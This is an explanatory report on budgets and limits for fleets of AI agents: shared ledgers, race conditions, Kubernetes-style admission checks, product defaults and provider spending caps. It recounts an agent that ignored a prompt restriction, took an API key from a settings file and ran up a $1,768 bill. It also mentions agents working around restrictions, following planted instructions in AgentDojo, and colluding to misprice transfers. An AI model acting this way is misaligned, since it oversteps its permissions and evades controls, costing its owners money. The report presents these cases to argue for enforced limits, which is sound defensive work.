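The owner of the 781 agents could instead give the whole tree a single budget of $100. The agents would then have to share it, and telling them how much is left isn't enough. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this with teams of three agents, one to plan, one to run commands and one to check the result. Each team could run 20 commands in total.

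Without enforcement, all five teams exceeded the limit of 20 commands, using 57 to 72. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the program around the agents kept the count and refused any command after the 20th, every team stopped at exactly 20. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also kept the teams within the limit. Neither the enforced count nor the quotas lowered the teams' average score for progress on the task. The test was small, with five runs of one task, but enforcing the limit was much more effective than showing the count.

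An enforced budget can still fail if two agents use it at the same moment. Suppose $10 is left and two sub-agents each want to make an $8 call. If both check the balance before either call is deducted, both find enough, and together they spend $16. Khan found this problem in 11 of the catalogued incidents. In Khan's tests, agents that shared a budget without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes the second agent wait until the program has deducted the first agent's spending, they never overspent.

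Lost messages can also make agents overspend. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget for two payments. Agents A and B get one payment each, and B makes its payment. A then sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the program assumes A has failed and returns A's payment to the budget. B spends that too. Then A's payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments from a budget for two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof that it didn't happen. This is safe, but some money may stay blocked for a payment that never took place.

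### Fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a whole fleet reacting to the same event. In the simulation, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in total over a trading day, counting only the money it couldn't recover if it had to undo the orders.

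These limits are inconsistent. If every agent placed a single order for the maximum amount, the orders would total $2.5 million. In the simulation the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it would lose about $625,000, which is two and a half times its tolerance.

The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In most steps, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order. Then an alert about a supplier's rising prices makes it sensible to buy immediately, and the chance rises to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. On average, the fleet proposes about 125 orders during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

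Mohammadi ran this 300 times. With only the individual caps, every order went through and the company exceeded its tolerance in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average. That is a loss of about $600,000, although no agent had broken a rule. With a shared ledger, the company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs.

The ledger keeps a running total for the company and must approve each order before the agent can place it. A separate pricing service, which the agents can't influence, estimates how much the company might lose on the order. If adding this estimate to the amounts already committed would exceed the budget of the agent, its workflow or the company, the ledger rejects the order. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three budgets in a single step, so two agents can't claim the same money.

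The ledger reserves a cautious 52% of each order's value, enough to cover the loss on 95% of orders. The average loss is 25% of an order's value, so a full ledger corresponds to an actual loss of about 48% of the tolerance (0.25/0.52). The simulated losses also averaged 48%.

Dividing the $250,000 equally would also keep the total safe, but each agent would get only $5,000. At the ledger's prices, that covers an order of about $9,600, which is less than the median order of around $15,000. Fixed quotas worked well for Heng's teams, perhaps because each agent's share of the commands was easier to predict. With a shared ledger, an agent that needs to buy can use money that the others don't need that day.

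### Stopping the fleet after the loss

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which lets orders through until the company's observed losses reach its tolerance and then halts the whole fleet. When losses were visible instantly, they ended the day at 1.03 times the tolerance. When they were visible only after 50 steps, which was as long as the alert lasted, they ended at 2.2 times, hardly better than with no circuit breaker.

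Many spending controls rely on billing data that arrives late, so when a fleet spends quickly, they can only limit later losses. In the earlier example, 1,000 runaway agents spending $50 an hour each would spend $50,000 an hour and use up all their individual caps in two hours, while AWS billing data can be a day late.

### What the factor of 48 means

In the paper, the loss under individual caps was 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The ledger kept the loss near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

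But Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 for every fleet size. The loss is about $12,000 per agent whether there are 50 agents, 200 or 1,000, so the total grows in proportion to the fleet. If the company had raised its tolerance by $5,000 for each new agent, the loss would have been about 2.4 times the tolerance at every size. The factor of 48 therefore comes from keeping the tolerance fixed as the fleet grows, not from a larger loss per agent.

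A fixed tolerance is still a reasonable assumption, because a company can create another 950 agents in a few weeks but won't have 20 times as much money to lose. Ten agents with the same individual caps were safe in the simulation. A company could therefore test its caps on a small fleet, find no problem, and later exceed its tolerance just by adding agents.

### The work a shared budget refuses

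The ledger achieves this by refusing orders. It approved all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Many of the refused orders may have been good, since buying before a price rise is sensible. The basic design approves orders as they arrive until the money runs out, so the ones it accepts aren't necessarily the most valuable.

The alert also used up the budget for the rest of the day, so later routine orders had to wait until it was renewed. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in 33% of runs. Letting a separate authority approve a small number of extra orders worked better. Allowing 50 of these restored 93% of the activity after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

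These costs are somewhat overstated, because the simulation never returned money to the budget when an order turned out to be recoverable.

### When the ledger has the wrong price

The ledger can only add up the prices it receives. When Mohammadi set them at half the correct level, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger indicated a problem. When the prices were four times the correct level, the fleet could carry out only 5% of its proposed purchases by value, though people would notice that failure quickly.

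A shared event can make every price wrong at once. In one test, the alert also reduced the share of an order's value that the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger showed it within budget. Updating the prices during the alert helped only if done almost immediately. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than not updating.

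Attackers can exploit prices too. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Splitting a transfer into small pieces was less effective against the ledger, because the ledger charges for the amount at risk rather than the number of transfers. The ledger let only $459,000 through, while the individual caps let through the full $1.5 million.

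Tokens are easier to price than purchases, since providers publish their rates and a developer can usually cap the length of a reply. Even so, Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a call. The method couldn't guarantee a bound for models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning, because the cap on the reply doesn't cover those tokens.

### Do real agents act together?

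The simulation assumes that a shared event makes many agents act at once. To check this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the outside actions an agent took, such as a refund or a deletion, depended largely on the task and varied little between runs. But Mohammadi treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet, which weakens the evidence. Agents with the same instructions would be expected to act alike, whereas the 50 purchasing agents each had their own product line.

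The other benchmark, AgentDojo, is closer to a real fleet. Agents working on different tasks read the same malicious instruction in a shared resource. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action, and the figure was 48% for the least effective of the 35 instructions. Mohammadi concludes that correlated actions are "the common case". But the benchmark tests planted instructions, so it doesn't measure how often a working fleet encounters one.

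Mohammadi hasn't tested the ledger in a running fleet. The accounting took only 2.6 microseconds per reservation, but that was on a single machine that kept everything in memory. A deployed ledger would have to survive crashes and coordinate between machines, which takes longer.

### Why a total cap doesn't replace individual caps

When agents have only a shared budget, one faulty agent can use it all up. Mohammadi simulated a rogue workflow that drew on the same ledger as a normal one, and the normal workflow's throughput fell to 48%. When the rogue workflow had its own budget within the total, the normal workflow's throughput was 89%.

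The same could happen in the fleet of 1,000 agents with a total cap of $20,000 a day. Suppose one of them is the invoice checker, and it makes the mistaken $20,000 lookup request from the earlier example before any other agent has spent anything. The total cap allows the request, which uses the whole day's budget, so the other 999 agents can't spend anything until the next day. If the invoice checker also has its own $100 cap, the system refuses the request and the others can keep working.

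## How can a limit be made a required step of creating an agent?

An organisation can most easily require a limit when someone creates an agent. A new agent needs credentials and a place to run, and whoever provides these can withhold them until the agent has a limit. The organisation can also add a limit later, but somebody then has to find the agent and persuade its owner to accept the restriction.

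### Accept, reject or fill in

When a request to create an agent includes no limits, the system can accept it, reject it, or fill in defaults. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example requests the invoice checker and states only its purpose. The table shows what might happen, with made-up values.

| Field | If the system accepts the request | What the accountant enters after a rejection | If the system fills in defaults |
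|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | "Finance" | The accountant, from the login |
| Purpose | Check invoices | Check invoices | Check invoices |
| Expiry | Never | 31 December 2099 | In 90 days |
| Spend | No limit | $50,000 a night | $10 a night |
| Tokens | No limit | 1 billion a night | 1 million a night |
| Running time | No limit | 24 hours a run | 1 hour a run |
| Steps | No limit | 100,000 a run | 100 a run |
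| Sub-agents | No limit | 50 | None |

If the system accepts the request, nothing stops the mistaken $20,000 lookup. Rejecting the request doesn't help much here either. The accountant doesn't know how many tokens an invoice takes, so they enter numbers large enough to avoid another rejection, and the agent ends up with a limit of $50,000 a night. A developer who had measured the agent's token use in testing would enter better numbers, so rejection suits people who can find out how much the agent needs.

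With the defaults, the agent can spend at most $900 (90 nights at $10) before somebody has to renew it, as long as the cap covers the lookups. At the end of the month, there may be more invoices than it can check in 100 steps. If so, it stops partway, and the accountant has to ask for 400 steps. That's annoying, but the accountant can base the request on a real run.

The system that creates agents should reject any request that doesn't state the agent's purpose, because no default can supply it. It can usually take the owner from the login, but if an automated deployment tool submits the request, the login belongs to the tool, so the system should require a person's name. It should fill in the remaining fields with defaults.

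It also needs a maximum, or the accountant could replace the $10 with $50,000. Inkeep's *Configure Runtime Limits* describes this arrangement on a platform for building agents. An agent uses its own setting if it has one and the platform's default otherwise, and it can't exceed the platform's maximum in either case. Rejecting a request above the maximum seems better than silently lowering the number, which would leave the owner to learn about the lower limit only when the agent stops.

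How much work a default limit creates depends on how high it is. If it's high enough for 95% of agents, 1,000 new agents lead to about 50 requests for a higher limit. If the system instead rejects every request that doesn't include a limit, up to 1,000 people have to work out their own.

### The precedent in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, has long had the same problem with processors and memory. By default, programs run with no limit on the computing resources they use, according to *Policies*, part of the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36. An administrator can change this with two kinds of rule, each of which applies to a namespace, a section of the system that typically belongs to one team.

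A ResourceQuota caps the total for the namespace, such as 20 GiB of memory. Kubernetes checks the total by adding up what each pod (a program, or a few programs that run together) has declared. A quota on processor time or memory also makes these declarations compulsory, presumably because Kubernetes can't add up undeclared amounts. It may reject a new pod that leaves them out.

A LimitRange supplies default values for the fields a pod leaves blank, and can also set a minimum and a maximum for each program. *Resource Quotas & LimitRanges* explains that Kubernetes fills in these defaults before it checks the quota, so the pod can still pass. According to *Kubernetes ResourceQuota and LimitRange*, an administrator who installs only the quota will first see a pod rejected with a message that it must specify its memory limit. An organisation introducing limits for agents would benefit from setting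 defaults before it starts rejecting agents without limits.

Kubernetes distinguishes between a request, the amount a program expects to need, and a limit, the most it may use. The same distinction is useful when deciding how many agents to admit to a fleet. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents had caps of $100 a day but typically spent $10, and the company capped the total at $20,000. The company could admit only 200 agents if it counted each agent's limit against the total, but all 1,000, with $10,000 to spare, if it counted the expected $10. It would then need a way to stop the fleet at $20,000 on days when many agents spent more than usual.

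Several details of the Kubernetes rules would cause trouble for agents too:

- Defaults can conflict with what the user did specify. In an example from the documentation, a program requests 0.7 of a processor core and states no limit. The LimitRange fills in a limit of 0.5, and Kubernetes refuses to run the program because the request exceeds the limit. Similarly, an accountant might ask for three sub-agents with $5 each and get a default cap of $10 for everything.
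- A quota doesn't make every declaration compulsory. If it covers temporary disk space, Kubernetes ignores pods that don't mention temporary disk space. A company that requires a spending cap but forgets the expiry date would leave a similar gap.
- Creation can appear to succeed. People usually create a Deployment, an object that creates pods for them. If the pods would exceed the quota, Kubernetes accepts the Deployment and then refuses some of its pods. In the same way, a scheduler might accept the invoice checker at 3 p.m. and have its first run refused at 2 a.m.

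Both rules apply only at admission, when someone asks Kubernetes to create or update something. If an administrator adds or tightens a rule, programs already running continue unchanged.

The biggest difference is that Kubernetes limits computing resources, such as processor use and memory, rather than spending. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies Kubernetes' mechanisms to agents and gives a template for the sandbox in which an agent runs the code it has written. The template allows one processor core and 1 GiB of memory, which would stop a faulty script from taking over a machine. But the invoice checker's model runs on the provider's computers, so the agent could spend thousands of dollars while barely using its own processor.

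A company can add the missing check itself, because Kubernetes lets an admission check query outside systems. Before admitting an agent, the check could query the service that issues model keys to confirm that the agent's key has a spending cap. The company also has to restrict who can change or delete the check, as the Kubernetes documentation advises for quotas. Neither the agent nor its creator should be able to do so.

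Someone should also test that the check works. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), whose company Aurite AI builds a control system for agents, admit in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that one of their components verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. An easy test is to submit a daily request for an agent with no limits and raise an alarm if the system accepts it unchanged.

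### Default limits in current products

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, does not require limits. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer can cap an agent's turns and spending, but the default for both is "No limit". Anthropic advises that "setting a budget is a good default for production agents", but the developer has to set it. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, also makes limits optional. According to Docker's *Budget*, a developer can cap a run's money, tokens and working time, but a run has no budget by default.

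OpenAI's Agents SDK, which runs inside the developer's own program, applies a default cap on turns when the developer doesn't set one, according to OpenAI's *Runner*. Tessl's copy of the reference for version 0.6.0 gives the default as 10. OpenAI's *Running agents* states that a run ends with an error if the agent exceeds the cap. OpenAI also publishes instructions for developers to build their own spending cap for each run.

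The other product is the Agents API, which runs agents on OpenAI's infrastructure and can keep them going for days. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced it as a public beta on 10 September. OpenAI's *Agents* lists 13 fields for a saved, reusable agent. None of them caps money, tokens, turns or time. There is no field for an owner, purpose or expiry date, although a developer could write these into a free-form metadata field. The only cap is on simultaneous sub-agents. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, an agent can delegate only if the developer turns delegation on, and it can then run up to six sub-agents at once unless the developer chooses another number.

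Some smaller products also set a limit by default. The chat application LibreChat gives agents 50 steps per run, and users can change the number for each agent up to a maximum that the administrator sets (*Agents Endpoint Object Structure*). Bernstein, a small open-source project, calculates the default. A complex task gets more turns than a simple one, and a fast model gets more than a slow one in the same time (*Explicit max_turns on task create*). Pydantic, which makes a framework for Python developers, offers spending caps per run, day or month as an add-on.

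| Product | Limits a developer can set | What applies if the developer sets none |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns and spend | No limit on either |
| Docker Agent | Money, tokens, working time | No limit on any of them |
| Pydantic AI's spending add-on | Spend per run, day or month | No spending limit |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns per run | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 |
| OpenAI's Agents API (saved agent) | Simultaneous sub-agents | No delegation, or 6 if the developer turns it on |
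| LibreChat | Steps per run | 50 steps |
| Bernstein | Turns per task | A number calculated from the task |
| Inkeep | Several, including transfers between agents | The platform's default |

None of these products requires the developer to choose a limit, and in 2025 some larger ones didn't either, though their defaults may have changed since. LangGraph, a widely used framework, stopped a run after 25 steps by default, and Google's Agent Development Kit stopped one after 500 model calls. AWS's AgentCore ended a session after eight hours. Group conversations in Microsoft's AutoGen had no default limit on turns.

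When a product does set a default limit, it is usually a number of steps and never an amount of money. This may be because ten steps means much the same to everyone, while a reasonable sum depends on the task and the model's price. But a step limit alone doesn't bound the cost, so an organisation that relies on these defaults won't know how much its agents could spend before they stop.

The period a limit covers also matters. Anthropic's Agent SDK counts only what the agent spends in the current call. Money spent earlier in a resumed session doesn't count, and clearing the conversation restarts the budget. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them. If the invoice checker had a $20 per-run cap, the mistyped schedule in the earlier example could cost $28,800 a day (1,440 runs × $20) without any run exceeding its cap.

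A daily cap prevents this. With a budget of $100 a day in Pydantic's add-on, once an agent has spent $100 across all its runs that day, its next request fails. Kubernetes also lets you set a quota on the number of jobs in a namespace, which its documentation recommends for this kind of badly configured schedule.

### How much defaults change what people do

There is good evidence that people tend to keep defaults, though none of it comes from agents. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. People were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was the default, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If 20% of developers would set a spending cap on their own, an effect of this size would raise the share with a cap to about 46%, by a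 standard conversion.

The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Employees would probably see a cap that their employer has set for all new agents as both.

I expect the effect to have the same direction for agents, but not the same size. Most participants faced a single choice and then moved on, while a developer whose agent keeps stopping at the default limit has a reason to raise it each time. If the default is too low, people could start entering the maximum out of habit. But many people who create agents never open the settings, so their agents keep the default limit.

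Microsoft and Google have both reported less compromise among accounts given security protections by default, and Microsoft found that most organisations kept them. In 2019 Microsoft began turning on basic protections for new business customers, including a second proof of identity at login. It reported in 2022 that organisations with these defaults experienced 80% less compromise than its business customers overall, and that most had left them on. Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step login, and reported in 2022 that compromises of their accounts had fallen by half.

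Neither result comes from a randomised experiment. Microsoft's newer customers may have differed from its older ones in other ways, and Google compared the same accounts before and after. The percentages measure how well a second login step stops thieves, so they can't show how much money a spending cap would save. The results do show that a default can stay on for most people in real organisations, even at very large scale.

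### Making the step hard to avoid

A template is the easiest place to add a limit. The consulting firm BCG recommends "golden paths", ready-made starting points for new agents that already include an identity, registration and monitoring. These could also include a spending cap, which developers would then get by default. But a template alone doesn't make the cap mandatory, because developers can still build an agent from scratch.

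The deployment pipeline, the automated sequence that tests and installs a program, is harder to avoid. It can block any agent whose configuration has no limits. This check covers every agent installed on the company's servers through the pipeline, including those that didn't start from the template. It doesn't cover agents on laptops or those that staff build in low-code tools, so it would miss the invoice checker.

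Admission control works one level lower, in the platform that runs the agent. It checks every request, whether it comes from a pipeline or from someone typing commands. Podala Narasimha points out that a rule in Kubernetes' own server still applies if an agent bypasses the company's gateway and uses a stolen credential. Low-code tools can have their own check if the vendor provides one. An agent on a laptop never submits a request to any of these platforms, so their checks don't cover it.

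The laptop agent still needs a model, and usually a key to access it. If the company issues keys only with a limit attached, the limit applies wherever the agent runs and whoever built it. *Why your AI agent needs a budget*, published by CheapestInference, a company that sells access to models, recommends giving each agent its own key and budget.

This is the firmest of the four points, but only if there is no easier way to get a key. If developers can still create unlimited keys on the provider's website, they'll probably do so the first time an agent hits its cap. The company also has to limit the total for each person or team, since someone with ten $20 keys can spend $200. If the accountant copies a key to a second agent, the two share the $20 limit, so the cost stays bounded, but the company sees only one agent.

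A cap on an agent's model key limits only its spending on the model. The invoice checker's $20,000 mistake goes through the supplier lookup service, which has a separate credential, so that credential needs a cap as well. Where a service can't cap its own keys, the company can put a gateway in front of it to enforce the cap and keep the real key in the gateway.

### What a sub-agent should inherit

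Sub-agents are usually created while their parent is running, so no person fills in a form for them, and their limits have to come from the parent's. Each sub-agent should get a share of the parent's cap, because giving each one a full copy would multiply the total.

Suppose the invoice checker has a $20 cap and sets aside $4 for each of its three sub-agents, which leaves $8 for itself. One sub-agent finishes after spending $1, and the remaining $3 goes back to the invoice checker. If another sub-agent starts one of its own, the money has to come from its $4. The amount spent plus the amount still set aside never exceeds $20.

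Tokens and steps can work in the same way, because one agent's use leaves less for the others. But three sub-agents can all run until 4 a.m. without using up each other's time, so each should inherit the parent's deadline. The owner and expiry date also carry over unchanged. The right to start further sub-agents should shrink with each generation until it reaches zero.

A simpler method is to have an agent and all the sub-agents below it share one budget. Anthropic does this in the Agent SDK, where spending by sub-agents counts towards the parent's cap. Once the total reaches the cap, new sub-agents fail to start and the system stops any still running in the background. Docker also lets delegated work share its parent's budget. With a shared budget, nobody has to divide the money in advance, but separate budgets are safer if one sub-agent goes wrong.

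One advantage of limiting credentials is that the limit can cover sub-agents too. OpenAI's Agents API lets sub-agents inherit the parent agent's connections to outside tools, along with their credentials. If a company using the API caps its credential for a lookup service, all the sub-agents' lookups count against that cap, and developers don't have to write code to divide it among the sub-agents.

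An agent that starts its own replacement should pass on only what remains of its budget.

### Bringing in the agents that already exist

A new admission rule doesn't affect agents that are already running. OpenAI's Agents API works like Kubernetes in this respect. Each session copies the saved agent's settings when it starts, so later changes apply only to new sessions, according to OpenAI. An administrator who lowers the number of sub-agents from six to two has to end the old sessions before the change applies everywhere. A developer can also override the saved settings for a single session, so they are only defaults and don't enforce a maximum.

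In Kubernetes, the old programs tend to disappear because each software update replaces them with new ones that have to pass the check. The invoice checker has run for eighteen months without an update. If its key never expires, a rule about new keys might not affect it for years.

The company can bring existing agents into the new process by giving every old key an end date. If the end dates are spread evenly over 90 days and the company has 1,000 agents, about 11 agents would need new keys each day. Each new key has a limit, which the company can base on the agent's recent spending. After 90 days, no old key works, and every agent that still uses one of the company's keys has been through the new process. The company may want to start with the most expensive agents, since they account for most of the financial risk.

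Agents with no owner to renew them will stop. That would be a good outcome for the invoice checker, but another forgotten agent might be doing something the company depends on, such as sending tax documents, and nobody would know until it failed. A warning period before the shutdown helps to find these agents. Kubernetes lets an administrator set a rule to warn about violations or record them before using it to block anything, and a company could do the same with renewals.

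Oswal and Cadeddu issue credentials that expire within minutes. If each agent's limit came with such a credential, a change to the limit would reach every agent within minutes.

### The objection that people will skip the step

Oswal and Cadeddu doubt that any registration step can work if a person has to complete it before the agent acts. An agent may exist for only one task, and anyone who can call a model can create one. They think people will either skip the step or find it so slow that they run their agents outside the system. A strict rule could then leave the company with fewer agents with limits than a lenient rule would.

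Users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil built 40,000 or more agents in one week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken about 3,300 hours, or a week's work for 83 people. Many of those agents were probably experiments that nobody opened again.

One option is to automate the step. In BCG's golden paths, a developer fills in one form, and a pipeline sets up the template and infrastructure and registers the agent when it goes live. BCG reports, without giving measurements, that this cuts setup from weeks to a day. A day is still a long time for someone who can build an agent in a low-code tool in about an hour. For these users, the system would have to fill in the limits as they create the agent.

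Oswal and Cadeddu also automate this step. In their system, the platform observes what a program is and where it runs, and issues a credential on that basis. Every agent needs a helper program running alongside it, and they call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. An agent under their controls takes several times as much code as one without them, but most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes far less effort than the first. They have tried the system only in a few private pilots and report no measured outcomes.

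I think automation answers the complaint about delay, because people would then review only the exceptions. If 5% of the 40,000 agents had needed more than the default, reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken about 167 hours, or a week's work for four people. The drawback is that an automatic step can record that an agent's purpose is "test" but can't judge whether the agent should exist.

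Making the step take no time only partly answers the complaint that people will skip it. They have less reason to avoid it, but some agents never reach it. An employee can run an agent on a laptop with a personal key, or with a model that runs on the laptop and needs no key. A vendor can switch on an agent inside software the company already pays for, where the company neither creates the agent nor issues its credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu write that a control that waits for an agent's request can't detect an agent that never sends one.

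BCG proposes blocking unregistered agents when they try to call a company system. This is a good second line of defence, because most useful agents eventually need company data. It wouldn't stop an agent that uses only outside services and an employee's credit card.

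## Where must a limit be enforced, and what should happen when it is reached?

A $20 cap on the invoice checker could be a sentence in its prompt, a counter in its program, a rule in a gateway, a setting at the model provider or a budget in the company's cloud account. The inventory might show the same $20 in each case, but these limits cover different spending, and the agent can ignore or change some of them.

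| Where the limit sits | What it counts | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Nothing | Everything, if the model doesn't comply | Anyone who can edit the prompt |
| The agent's own code | Steps, tokens and money in one run | Other runs, and programs the agent has started | The developer, and the agent if it can edit its code |
| A gateway | Calls from any agent that pass through it | Calls that take another route | The team that runs the gateway |
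| The model provider's account | The provider's own charges | Other providers, paid tools, rented machines | The account's administrators |
| The cloud account | Machines, storage and models rented from that cloud | Other companies' bills, and spending too recent to appear | Cloud administrators, and any agent with their credentials |

### A limit that was only an instruction

Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, has published an account of relying on a prompt to enforce a limit. It was testing agents on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and the runs were meant to stay within a subscription the company already paid for. The only safeguard was a line in the prompt telling the agent not to use a particular API key. One night an agent couldn't finish a run in the intended way, found the key in a settings file and used it. The key's provider charged for every token, and the night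 cost $1,768.

Five runs cost $4,167, which was 94% of that month's spending on the key. By these figures, all other use of the key came to about $266. The key had no cap, 161 scripts shared it, and the company had set up no alert, so people learned of the problem from the bill. A $500 monthly cap would have prevented most of the loss, but reaching it would also have stopped every other script that used the key. Improvado now recommends a separate capped key for each task.

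It also took the key out of the settings file, so agents could no longer read it and use it to spend money. It reports that daily spending fell from about $278 to under $2, though some of that fall may only reflect the end of the benchmark runs.

A firmer instruction would not have been a limit, though it might have worked that night. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that a prompt makes an action less likely but cannot stop the model from taking it. If agents obeyed an instruction 99.9% of the time, a fleet with 1,000 runs a day would break it about once a day. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had worked around restrictions, so a limit has to be outside the agent's reach.

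### Counters in the agent's code

A counter in the agent's program stops the agent, and can do so cleanly between two steps. AWS, for instance, lets developers cap the iterations, time and tokens of each call to an agent on its AgentCore platform.

Kaptein and colleagues still class checks inside the agent's code as self-regulation, because nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent, and an agent that can write code might bypass them. That seems too harsh for the invoice checker, which can't edit its own program and so couldn't bypass its step counter. But the counter covers only one run of one agent, so it can't count a second copy that someone has started by mistake.

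### What a gateway can count

A gateway can count usage across runs, restarts and agents because it holds the real credentials and every call must pass through it. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes such a gateway for companies whose developers use Claude Code. An administrator can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month, and the gateway refuses further requests from anyone over a cap. It also logs who changed a cap, with the old and new values.

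A group cap applies to each member separately, so a cap of $500 a month for a group of 1,000 developers permits $500,000 a month in total. The gateway checks a developer's past spending against the cap before each request, but adds the cost of that request only after the response. Sub-agents that send requests at the same time can therefore exceed the cap, like the two in the earlier example that shared the last $10.

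The company also has to decide what happens when the gateway can't reach its spending records. By default, Anthropic's gateway lets requests through so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work, but an administrator can make it refuse them. Kaptein and colleagues regard refusal as the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the guarantee. An hour without checks would normally cost the example fleet of 1,000 agents about $400, but $50,000 if a shared fault struck during that hour.

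A gateway for model calls doesn't count an agent's other purchases. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announces a service that lets agents pay for data and content from digital wallets. AWS enforces payment limits in its infrastructure, outside the agent.

### Alerts and late bills

OpenAI's *Spend limits* offers customers both alerts and hard limits, and only the hard limits make requests fail.

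An alert can also come too late. Improvado notes that a monthly threshold wouldn't have caught its expensive night, because the month had just begun. It recommends basing alerts on how a key's hourly spending compares with its normal rate.

Cloud billing data adds a further delay. AWS updates the data behind its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it sends a notification. A budget can also trigger an action, such as blocking new machines, but that action relies on the same delayed data. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* reports a similar delay for actual costs, usually up to a day but sometimes longer.

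The next table shows how much money could be spent in that time. The ten-minute column is for comparison with a faster control. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says a spending cap on Google's Gemini models takes effect after about ten minutes.

| Case | Per hour | In 10 minutes | In 12 hours | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One runaway from the earlier example | $50 | $8 | $600 | $1,200 |
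| The machines in the DN42 incident | $270 | $45 | $3,240 | $6,480 |
| A stolen AWS key | $583 | $97 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| 1,000 runaways at once | $50,000 | $8,333 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |

The stolen key belonged to a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. According to InfoQ, attackers used it to call Claude models through AWS and spent $14,000 in a day.

Some warnings arrive much sooner than the bill. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log shows a new machine or a model call within minutes. An alarm on the creation of large machines could have caught the DN42 agent early, but it would not have removed the machines by itself unless it triggered a program that deleted them.

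### Which providers offer hard caps in late 2026

Several large providers now let customers set a hard cap in dollars.

| Provider | What a customer can cap | A gap to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or project, per month | Spending can go slightly over while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic | An organisation or workspace, per month | A cap on the default workspace may miss some use, including its hosted agents |
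| Google Cloud | One service in one project, per month | Requests in progress finish, and stored data and running machines still cost money |
| AWS | A user, group or application that calls models through its gateway | Machines and other cloud services |

Mistral, a French model developer, also rejects requests once a workspace reaches its monthly cap, according to Mistral's *Usage limits*.

The newest caps are from AWS, which announced them at its December 2026 conference, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Goldstuck also reports that AWS's chief executive had seen customers pause agent projects because they couldn't predict the cost. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) cites Uber, which used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped its users' spending.

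These caps mostly cover models. Google Cloud applies its caps to four services: two that provide models and agents, and two that run customers' code on demand. It doesn't apply them to ordinary virtual machines, so neither Google's caps nor AWS's new ones would have stopped a bill like the one in the DN42 incident. To limit spending on virtual machines, a company still has to restrict which types an agent can create and how many.

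Providers can also change what a cap does. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's promise to reject requests from a project that had passed its monthly cap. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quotes new wording that makes the monthly budget a soft threshold, so requests continue after it is passed. Torii, a software vendor, dates the return of hard caps to 22 July 2026. A company that set a cap in 2024 and did not check it again may have had only an alert for part of that time. It can test whether caps now block requests by setting one of a few cents on a spare project and seeing whether requests fail once it is passed.

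Some spending caps are too high to be much help against a runaway fleet. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps that apply even if the customer sets none: $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Customers on custom terms have no such cap. On the $200,000 tier, an organisation can send Claude Opus 5.5 10 million new input tokens and receive 2 million output tokens every minute. At $5 and $25 per million, the prices Anthropic's gateway assumes for a model it doesn't recognise, this would cost $100 a minute. A runaway fleet could therefore spend the full $200,000 in about 33 hours, or sooner if it also used other models.

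A monthly cap also allows uneven spending. If the company replaced the invoice checker's limit of $20 a night with one of $600 a month, the agent could spend all $600 on the first night and then do nothing for the rest of the month. Each provider also counts only its own charges, so a company that caps three providers at $10,000 each has capped its total at $30,000.

### Reserving the money before each call

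A gateway can avoid overspending by reserving the maximum cost of a call before making the call, as the fleet ledger described earlier does for purchases. After the call, it charges the actual cost and releases the rest.

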